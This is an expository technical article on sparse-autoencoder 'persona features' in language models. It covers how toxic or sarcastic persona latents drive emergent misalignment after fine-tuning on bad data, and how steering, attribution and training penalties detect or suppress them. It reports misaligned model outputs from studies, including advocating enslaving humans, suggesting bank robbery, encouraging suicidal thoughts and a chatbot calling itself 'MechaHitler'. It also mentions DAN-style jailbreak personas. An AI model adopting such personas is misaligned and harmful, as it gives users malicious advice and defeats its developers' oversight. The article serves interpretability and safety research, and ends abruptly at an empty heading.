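# Sparse-autoencoder persona features and how their activation changes during a single generation

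## What persona features are and what it means to follow one

A persona feature is a part of a language model's internal state that tracks what kind of character the model is writing as. One feature might be strong whenever the speaker is cruel, and another whenever the speaker is sarcastic, whatever the subject or wording. Researchers find these features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a sum of separate components. In the best-known case, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identified a "toxic persona" component in GPT-4o. Of the components tested, it had the strongest control over whether the model turned malicious after training on bad advice.

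Following a persona feature means recording how strongly it activates at each token of a single response. Most published measurements instead average over a whole response, a conversation turn or a set of prompts, so they cannot show whether the feature grew, faded or fluctuated as the model wrote.

### How a chat model writes, and where its state sits

A chat model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's message and its own output, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so any difference between its internal state at token 5 and at token 200 comes from the text added in between, all of which the model wrote. Once the model has written one menacing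 sentence, that sentence becomes part of the context that shapes the next. A character could in principle reinforce itself this way, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

This state is the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 numbers. $x(t)$ denotes this vector at token $t$, taken at one chosen layer. It depends only on the tokens up to and including $t$, so an observer can compute it while the model is still generating the response.

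A few formatting tokens, called the turn boundary, separate the user's message from the reply. The model computes the first word of its reply from its state at the last of these tokens, so a persona can already be active before the reply has any text. The "assistant persona" latent, a GPT-4o feature described in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, is most active on that last token.

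### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE describes $x(t)$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed, the encoder and decoder are

$$z(t) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x(t) - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x}(t) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(t) + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

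The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each dictionary entry. Multiplying by this matrix gives each entry a score, called its pre-activation. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining score by that entry's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, sums the results, and adds back a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small.

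Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, or feature. The column $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $z_i(t)$ is its activation at token $t$. Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o dictionary has 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active at any one token.

The other common sparsity rule is JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced for SAEs. It gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$ and sets scores below that threshold to zero, leaving higher scores unchanged. Training penalises the number of active latents, so that number can vary from token to token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released Google's open SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and these SAEs use JumpReLU.

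A toy example shows the arithmetic and an easy mistake to make. The residual stream has three numbers, the dictionary has four latents, there is no offset, the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, and $k = 2$. The residual stream is $x = (1.3, 1.5, 3.0)$ at the first token and $x = (2.5, 0.6, 3.0)$ at the second.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Score, token 1 | TopK, token 1 | Score, token 2 | TopK, token 2 | JumpReLU, token 2 (θ = 1.6) |
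|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |

Latent 4's score at the first token is 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98. Latents 3 and 4 remain active, and the reconstruction is 3.0 × (0, 0, 1) + 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.188, 1.584, 3.0), which is a distance of 0.14 from the original.

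Suppose latent 4 is the persona feature. Its score at the second token is still 1.98, but its activation under TopK drops to zero because latent 1 now scores higher. A plot of the activation would make the persona appear to vanish, although only the latent's rank had changed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), also from OpenAI, describes replacing TopK after training with a JumpReLU that has one shared threshold, set so that $k$ latents are active per token on average. Each latent's activation then no longer depends on the other latents' scores.

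SAEs also lose information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The lost information may include some of what makes up a character, so an inactive persona feature is weaker evidence than an active one.

### Characters, the Assistant and emergent misalignment

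A persona is a character with consistent traits that a model can write as. Models learn many personas in pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, because predicting text from novels, forums and interviews requires predicting what very different people would say. Developers then use post-training to give the model its default persona, the helpful Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as a mix of fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training against a written specification.

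*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the Assistant as a persona, like a character in a story that the model generates. According to a summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the writer nostalgebraist had earlier argued that developers left this character underspecified and that patterns from the training data fill the gaps. If either account is roughly right, another character could replace the Assistant mid-conversation without any change to the weights.

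A latent counts as a persona feature only if its activation tracks a kind of character and steering with it produces that character. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of the latent's decoder direction in the residual stream while the model runs. A latent that fires on the word "execution" meets neither condition. Wang and colleagues also distinguish a simulated character with consistent traits from a single trait, and they put their toxic persona latent in the first category.

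Researchers found that latent by studying emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas. Ordinary GPT-4o first suggests freelance work, selling valuables and short-term consulting, while the version fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice first suggests robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting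 money.

Wang and colleagues propose that the fine-tuning amplifies a persona the model already had. A persona that gives reckless advice makes the bad training answers more probable, so strengthening it reduces the training error but also strengthens the persona's other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so it is not limited to GPT-4o. They asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions and sampled 30 answers per question. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% for models fine-tuned on good advice from the same fields. Even in the worst model, about two thirds of the answers stayed below the misalignment threshold. Calling a model "emergently misaligned" therefore doesn't specify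 which of its responses go wrong, or at which token.

### What counts as change, and over what span

A single generation runs from the first token after the turn boundary to the token that ends the reply. In a reasoning model, it includes the chain of thought that the model writes before its answer. If the generation has $T$ tokens, the trajectory of latent $i$ is the sequence $z_i(1), z_i(2), \dots, z_i(T)$.

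The literature mostly reports two other kinds of change. One is change across training checkpoints. Vetter and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, average a latent's activation over the tokens of each prompt and then over all prompts,

$$Z_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t z_i(t)\right],$$

and subtract the value for a well-behaved model from the value for a misaligned one. The outcome is one number per latent for a pair of models. It cannot reveal the shape of any response: trajectories of (0, 1, 3, 4), (4, 3, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) all have a mean of 2.

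The other is change across the turns of a conversation, or persona drift. Lu and colleagues measured how far a model's activations lay from their usual Assistant region, taking one average per turn. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from that region and ended by encouraging suicidal thoughts. The weights are fixed across turns, as they are within a response, but each turn brings a new user message, which may cause some of the movement. No new outside text arrives during a single response, so that is the best place to look for a persona that strengthens itself.

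Models also differ in how quickly they change. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied a theatrical, in-character style of writing that the default Assistant sometimes adopts in response to emotional messages. Gemma-3-4B switched into it immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. A per-turn average would show Llama's drift but not the moment when Gemma switched.

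Trajectories are usually jagged, and some latents are better suited to tracking than others. Danilov and colleagues linked two Gemma latents to the theatrical mode. One fires on only 1–3% of tokens, mostly around the turn boundary, while the other stays on through continuous spans of character speech, covering 21–43% of tokens. Only the second gives a trajectory worth plotting. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) observed in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that many ordinary SAE features change almost from token to token even when the meaning of a passage holds steady. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent's highest activations often fall on tokens that look harmless by themselves. A spike or a zero on a single token is therefore weak evidence of who is speaking.

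### When a character has taken over

Persona takeover is a sustained stretch of a response written as an unrequested character other than the Assistant. Annotators must be able to identify it from the text alone, because if the definition also depended on the latent's activation, the latent would detect takeover by construction.

"Sustained" rules out a stray phrase or a single sour joke. The minimum length is a convention, and two consecutive full sentences is reasonable if the annotator sets it before seeing any activations. For "written as another character", the annotator can use labels from Lu and colleagues. Their judge model marked a response as fully role-playing if the speaker took on the role and never mentioned being an AI, and as somewhat role-playing if the speaker still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. It marked all other responses as not role-playing.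 Lu and colleagues labeled whole responses to prompts that requested the role, but an annotator can label a passage just as well.

The "nobody asked for" condition excludes the most cases. A pirate voice that the user requested is not takeover, and neither is a murderer's monologue in a commissioned story or a war criminal's words quoted in a history answer. A jailbreak prompt that orders the model to become an unrestricted character also counts as a request, even if the result is harmful. Latent activations do not reliably separate these cases from takeover. On web text, the toxic persona latent activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, which are often legitimate writing.

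Some persona takeovers are easy to recognize. Anthropic's *persona vectors* recounts that xAI's chatbot Grok briefly sometimes identified itself as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. The bank-robbery list is harder to classify because it keeps the Assistant's tidy format and announces no new identity. It seems right to count it as a takeover, since ten cheerful criminal suggestions in a row express someone else's values, but one bad idea among nine sensible ones would not qualify. A subtly wrong medical answer in the Assistant's usual voice is misaligned but involves no takeover. Gemma's theatrical episodes are takeovers, often without malice, in which the model produces stage directions and odd, immersive wording that nobody requested. The span-firing latent was active at some point in 4.3% of the default-Assistant samples, though each reply was only 50 tokens long, too short to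 show a character that appears late.

A recorded trajectory raises three questions. The first is whether the feature strengthens as the response proceeds or is already at full strength at the first token. The second is how the feature relates to the Assistant's own features, and whether they fall when it rises. The third is how far a developer can trust the feature as a warning, since it may also rise when a user has simply asked for a villain.

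## Finding the features that represent a misaligned character

A dictionary of 2.1 million latents is too long to read through, so Wang and colleagues narrowed the search for a misaligned character with model diffing, which means comparing a model's latent activations before and after fine-tuning. A latent's activation can rise without contributing to the bad behaviour, so the researchers then steered the model with the latents whose activation had risen and kept those that changed what it wrote.

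### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The GPT-4o search had five steps.

1. They trained the SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists after pre-training and before any chat training, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They expected the representations behind broad generalization to form in pre-training. The same dictionary then encoded the chat model and all its fine-tuned versions.
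2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the latents by the increase in mean activation, leaving out the system message and averaging over nine misaligned models, and took the top 1,000 as candidates. A latent's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
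3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. A GPT-4o grader scored the answers, and the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment went forward.
4. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and took the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment under this limit formed the final set.
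5. They read the web pages and chat logs on which each of the ten was most active, with OpenAI's o3 model proposing descriptions. They also listed the vocabulary tokens that each decoder direction most closely points towards, a technique called the logit lens.

The limit on incoherence is needed because steering strongly enough along almost any direction breaks the model's language. Latents differ in how much steering they tolerate, so a single fixed strength would understate the effect of the more tolerant ones. Subtracting the ten directions from misaligned models also reduced their misalignment. In both cases the steering strength was constant throughout the text, so the results measure the share of bad responses but not when a character appears within a response.

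The size of the increase predicted the effect poorly. None of the nine latents that rose more than #10 reached the final ten, but #573 did.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. This is closer to a real audit, where nobody knows in advance which prompts will expose the problem. The last column of the table gives each latent's rank in that version.

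| Latent | Label | Text on which it is most active | Rank from fine-tuning data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters | 58 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice | 73 |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Reports of somebody else's sarcasm | 45 |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines from fictional characters | 47 |
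| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense | 795 |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction | Below 1,000 |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres | 573 |
| #249 | Understatement | Serious events played down in stories | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky negative reviews | 316 |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | Below 1,000 |

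The four strongest latents all stay in the top 100, so an auditor who read 100 descriptions would have found them. The auditor would still need a grader and a set of revealing prompts to confirm that the latents cause anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because the behaviour was known, the grader was reliable, and only a brief fine-tuning run separated the two models.

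### Different latents, different misbehaviour

Steering with latent #10 gives answers in the style of a comically evil character. When asked which historical events it would change, the steered model's answer was to enslave and kill more of North America's native population for personal profit. This latent increases illegal recommendations but not false statements of fact. The sarcasm latent, #31, increases false statements, and #55 has the strongest effect on how often answers are satirical or absurd.

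Fine-tuned models show mixtures of these effects, and none had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched that of any single latent. Training on obviously wrong advice tends to activate #31 and #55 and produces models that give more absurd answers, whereas training on subtly wrong advice tends to activate #249, the understatement latent. Someone who tracked only #10 through a response could therefore miss a character that mainly states falsehoods confidently.

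The grading rules also influenced which latents ranked highest. The grader had a separate category for satirical answers but could not use it for harmful ones, even if they looked like jokes. A sarcastic recommendation to rob a bank therefore counted as misaligned, so sarcasm latents could rank highly. The search found different latents when the test prompts changed. For a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, Wang and colleagues used prompts about deception, sabotage of oversight and invented facts, and found one latent for characters who lie to each other and another for descriptions of crimes.

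Another experiment supports their proposal that bad training data rewards a reckless persona. They steered the original GPT-4o with #10 and measured how well the steered model predicted the fine-tuning data. Steering lowered the prediction error on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice.

### Selecting latents by attribution

Model diffing requires a second model, and its first filtering step can discard an important latent whose activation rises only slightly. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular completion. This method works on a single model, provided it sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt.

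Let $C$ be a bad completion of a prompt, and let $L$ be the log-loss on $C$. Let $a_t$ be the residual stream at prompt token $t$, $\bar{a}$ its average over a wide range of prompts, and $d_i$ the unit-length decoder direction of latent $i$. If latent $i$ helped to produce $C$, then resetting the component $a_t \cdot d_i$ to its average value $\bar{a} \cdot d_i$ should make $C$ less probable and so raise $L$.

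Measuring that rise exactly takes a separate run of the model for each latent, which is too expensive for two million of them. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids the extra runs. The reset moves the activation by

$$\Delta a = -\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)\, d_i,$$

and for a small move the loss changes by the gradient $g_t = \nabla_{a_t} L$ times the move:

$$\Delta L \approx g_t \cdot \Delta a = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big) = \delta_{i,t}.$$

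The quantity $\delta_{i,t}$ is the latent's attribution at that token. It is large and positive if the latent is unusually active and increasing its activation would make $C$ more probable. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average it over the prompt tokens, subtract the same average for a good completion $C'$ of the same prompt, and then average the difference over many such pairs.

In an invented example with one prompt token, a user asks for ways to make money. The excess, $(a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i$, is the same for both completions because they share a prompt. The slope is $g_t \cdot d_i$.

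| Latent | Excess | Slope for C | Slope for C′ | Attribution to C | Attribution to C′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villain | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| List format | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Money | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insults | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting by activation alone would rank the money latent first, although it favours neither completion. Selecting by slope alone would pick the insult latent, which could have produced the bad answer but was not active. The list-format latent contributes most to $C$ but drops out because it contributes just as much to $C'$, which leaves only the villain latent.

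The approximation is inaccurate if the slope changes between the two values. Suppose the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 as a latent's excess goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an excess of 2 the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero, yet resetting the latent would raise the loss by 0.8. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope along the whole path. The average is −0.4, and multiplying it by the excess of 2 gives −0.8, the latent's actual effect on the loss.

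Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the simple version to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions. They compared the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference against the 100 with the largest activation difference between this model and an aligned one. More of the attribution latents could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. They found the same result using 148 pairs for a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. This is good evidence for choosing attribution when both kinds of completion are available. But the score covers only prompt tokens, so it favours latents that are active before the reply begins. Finding a character that emerges in the tenth sentence would require extending the calculation to the response.

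The same latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", came first in both searches. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent in either list of 100. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it makes the model aggressive and incendiary. That looks more like a genre and a tone than a character, so a latent can have the largest causal effect on misalignment without being a persona feature.

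### Replications in open models

An early replication in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B used activations from a single position, the last token of the prompt template, just before the model writes its first word. It computed the difference in mean activations between the original model and one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, then selected the 200 latents, from a dictionary of 131,072, whose decoder directions were closest to that difference. One Llama latent was most active on jailbreak prompts that order the model to play an evil character called DAN ("Do Anything Now"). When steered with this latent and offered a wish, the model asked for a nuclear meltdown. Another latent was active on the opening quotation mark of a discriminatory remark. The choice of position probably favours latents like this one, which predict upcoming text.

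Setting ten hand-picked latents to zero at one layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned responses but did not eliminate them. Activation of the same latents also rose, though less, in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, so part of the increase comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Wang and colleagues' dictionary may have missed some relevant latents, because it was trained only on pre-training text, and such dictionaries yielded substantially fewer of them than dictionaries trained on chat data.

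Vetter and colleagues dealt with the first problem by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes common to both cancel out. Most of the 200 latents that rose the most were unrelated to alignment and concerned things like prompt structure or particular tokens. The researchers read the latents' descriptions and chose 25 to 39 per model that seemed related to jailbreaks, harm, manipulation or sarcasm. About a fifth of these produced misalignment when steered. The rates in the table are shares of responses, with incoherence again held to 10%.

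| Model | Candidates | Produced misalignment | Strongest feature | Highest rate, steering | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% |

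In three of the four models, steering with a single feature direction produced more misalignment than the fine-tuning that led to its discovery. The Gemma 3 feature is the closest match to GPT-4o's toxic persona. When steered with it, the model calls itself a harmful assistant and proposes cruel plans, though it sometimes adds that they are hypothetical. This feature ranked 120th, 87th and 92nd by increase in activation on the medical, legal and security datasets. A sarcasm feature ranked higher, between 24th and 32nd, but steering with it never produced more than 11.3% misalignment. Across all four models, rank did not predict steering effect, which agrees with the GPT-4o result.

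Choosing latents by reading their descriptions did help. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered each model with 50 random latents from the same top 200. Their best coherent misalignment rates averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the chosen latents. So steering strongly with an arbitrary latent whose activation rose is not enough to make a model misaligned.

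Subtracting a feature that can produce misalignment does not always remove the misalignment. Subtracting the Gemma 3 feature reduced the misalignment rate from 35.0% to 5.4% in the medical model but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the legal one. Subtracting the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behaviour across the three fields. Presumably the fine-tuned models' misalignment partly had other causes.

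### Holding the latents down during training

If a few latents cause emergent misalignment, a developer should be able to prevent it by stopping them from growing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 20 latents through a similar sequence of diffing, steering and calibration, then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For latents that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

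$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_k \text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{new}}(t) - z_k^{\text{base}}(t)\big)^2\Big],$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and $t$ runs over the tokens of the training answers. If a latent has activation 1.0 in the base model, a value of 1.5 costs 0.25 and a value of 0.6 costs nothing. A mirror-image term covers latents that fall. A weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty relative to the ordinary training loss.

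The models were still trained to give bad financial advice, which worked against the penalty. Without the penalty, 40% of responses to a held-out set of general prompts were misaligned. This fell to 21% at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ with almost no loss of coherence, and to 2.8% at $\lambda = 100{,}000$, where 12% of responses were incoherent. Penalizing the latents found with financial advice also worked in other fields. Averaged over six of these fields at $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1%. Penalizing random latents, or latents chosen only for having the largest rise in activation, gave little or partial protection.

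With more epochs of training, misalignment gradually came back despite the penalty, even when every layer above the blocked one was frozen. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the blocked layer's activations with those of the base model as each token was generated, misalignment disappeared, so the signal was still passing through that layer. A new search there found other latents that could steer the behaviour. Training had probably shifted the signal to latents outside the original 20. A persona latent found in one checkpoint can therefore stop being a good marker after further training, and a flat trajectory in the newer checkpoint is only weak evidence against misalignment until someone repeats the search.

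### SAE, crosscoder, mean difference or neurons

An SAE trained on one model can only represent changes using directions it has already learned. A crosscoder learns a joint dictionary for two models, with one shared set of latents and a separate decoder for each model. If a latent's decoder vector is long in the fine-tuned model and short in the base model, the latent mostly represents something fine-tuning added. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow fine-tuning because they are trained to reconstruct activations, and a small, rare change contributes little to the reconstruction error.

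Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a second error term. With $\Delta$ as the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, and $z_\Delta$ as the reserved latents, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|\Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta\big\|^2.$$

The reserved latents must therefore account for the change by themselves. The method found a latent with a confirmed causal effect in all ten fine-tuned models tested, while the best of the older crosscoders succeeded in six. No latent stood out when a model was compared with an identical copy of itself, so the extra term doesn't seem to create false differences.

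In the emergently misaligned models, the method found a "toxic persona" latent and another that controls refusal. The top examples for the toxic persona latent include sexual role-play, manipulation and cryptocurrency tips. Risky financial advice was one of the training sets, so this latent may represent both a character and the subject of the training data. Tracking the latent through a response is also awkward, because the crosscoder needs both models to process the text before it can compute activations.

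The alternative that takes the least compute doesn't use a dictionary. It averages the activations on misaligned completions, subtracts the average on aligned ones, and uses the resulting vector as the direction. Wang and colleagues describe concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that adding such a vector made an aligned model misaligned and that removing it made several misaligned models better behaved. The projection onto this vector has a value at every token, and stronger activations in other latents cannot set it to zero, as they can for an SAE latent. But the vector combines everything that differs between the two sets of completions, including character, tone and topic. An SAE can separate #10 from #31, which produce different misbehaviour.

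In late 2026 several researchers argued for returning to the model's own neurons, the hidden units inside each layer's feed-forward block. Interpretability researchers had moved to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading and that most neurons are now understandable even in very large models. He estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

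In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they write to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In *Part 2*, they found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

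This makes neurons a serious option for model diffing, since they need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. It does not show that a character has its own neuron, because even a neuron with a single function may be one of hundreds that together represent a villain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token to predict text almost as well as they do with all of them. The share fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. An SAE latent still seems the best default for following a character through a response, because most of the causal evidence about characters comes from SAE latents. A mean-difference projection takes little compute and can serve as a check on the latent.

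### Character, tone, genre or topic

Wang and colleagues apply the persona label not only to latent #10 but also to #89, #31 and #55, which they call "sarcastic persona" latents. The label matters when tracking whether another persona has taken over, because a response can contain sarcasm or violent subject matter while the Assistant persona is still writing it.

The best evidence that latent #10 represents a misaligned character comes from jailbreak prompts. Many jailbreaks ask for harmful material, but only some tell the model to become a different character. The latent's peak activation on a prompt separated persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93, so a random persona jailbreak scored higher than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. A latent for harmful topics should not separate them so well. However, the grader counted only personas that were "transgressive"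 and described in detail, and such prompts probably also contain more talk of wrongdoing, which could explain part of the separation.

The other evidence that #10 represents a character is mixed. Steering with it produces an evil character that stays consistent across questions about history, wishes and religion, as we would expect if the latent represented a character. But the logit lens gives words such as "killing" and "executions", which fit a topic equally well, and some of the chat passages with the highest activations are requests for offensive jokes, with no character in them. "Toxic persona" is a reasonable name, but the latent also seems to represent some general offensiveness.

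Reasoning models provide separate evidence that emergent misalignment involves characters. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. These models' chains of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or DAN, and such personas appeared on substantially more prompts than with models rewarded for correct answers. This finding concerns whole models, so it does not show that latent #10 was responsible.

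The evidence that the sarcasm latents represent a character is weaker. All three respond to instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant, and #89 stays active through long passages of bad advice, as a latent for a speaker's character would. But #31 is most active on third-person reports of sarcasm, such as a statement that a politician adopted a sarcastic tone, and the writer of such a report may not be sarcastic. The understatement and scathing-review latents seem to represent tones, and the fan-fiction and first-person latents seem to represent genres. A genre latent may cause misalignment by moving the model from the Assistant's voice into that of a narrator, who can say things the Assistant wouldn't.

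The range of topics that activate a feature is not enough to determine whether it represents a character. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated each feature. The top pages for the villain features concentrated on a few topics, while those for the sarcasm and jailbreak features spread so widely that in some cases no topic made up more than 10% of them. A feature with a wide spread does not represent a topic, but it could represent a tone rather than a character. The narrow spread of the villain features leaves open the possibility that they are partly about villainous subjects.

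A cleaner test would vary the speaker and the content separately. The table lists four passages and the kind of latent each should activate.

| Passage | Violence latent | Sarcasm latent | Fiction latent | Villain latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrepentant swindler, quoted in an interview, gives sound gardening advice | No | No | No | Yes |
| A historian describes a massacre | Yes | No | No | No |
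| A kind friend teases someone about burnt toast | No | Yes | No | No |
| A fairy tale about a generous baker | No | No | Yes | No |

The swindler's passage needs enough earlier text to establish who is speaking, and each row needs many examples because activations on single tokens are noisy. A latent that activates on the historian's passage but not on the swindler's is a violence detector, and its activation will rise in any honest answer about the Second World War. The other half of the test is to steer with each latent on harmless prompts. A villain latent should bring out several traits together, such as greed, contempt and a wish for control, while a tone latent should change the wording and leave the advice mostly intact.

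## Features of the Assistant and how they trade off with other characters

The GPT-4o search ranked latents by how much fine-tuning on bad advice had raised their activation. OpenAI later examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. Several seem to represent the helpful Assistant, and adding them back can repair a misaligned model. If the Assistant's features fall whenever another character's features rise, a developer could monitor either group to detect that character taking over. Monitoring the Assistant's features would miss the change if they stayed active alongside the other character's.

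### The latents that fall

Negative numbers mark latents whose activation fell, so #-1 had the largest drop, and #-249 is unrelated to the understatement latent #249. OpenAI added each of the 1,000 latents to the misaligned models, at the fixed strength from the earlier search, and listed the ten that best restored good behaviour. Seven of these concern answering questions or giving advice: one for explanatory content (#-1), two for the answer part of question-and-answer text (#-348 and #-278), and four for directive, planning, lifestyle and supportive advice (#-505, #-135, #-950 and #-860). The other three respond to sad news (#-66), quotations in official announcements (#-75) and formal documents (#-249). The dictionary came from GPT-4o's base model, so these directions probably predate the Assistant persona.

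Latent #-1 also repaired the misaligned models most effectively. Adding it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% across these models, whereas adding any of the other nine latents made them less coherent.

OpenAI calls #-1 the "assistant persona" latent because of where it is active. In chat transcripts it peaks on the last token before the reply, where it is more active than any other latent in the dictionary. It is also active on many tokens of the reply, and weakly active on "ChatGPT" in the system message and "you" in the user's message. When GPT-4o answered a set of questions once as the assistant and once as a user, #-1 ranked ninth among the latents that were more active in the assistant's answers. This is the best evidence for the label because the questions were the same both times.

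The label still has the same weakness as "toxic persona". On web pages, #-1 responds most to instructional, consumer-oriented explanations, which are a genre. GPT-5 described answers steered towards #-1 as clear, neutral and practical, and answers steered away from it as creative, abstract and whimsical. That could be a difference of tone. A low value mid-reply might therefore only mean that the Assistant is writing something creative, such as a poem.

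### Why repair is easier than damage

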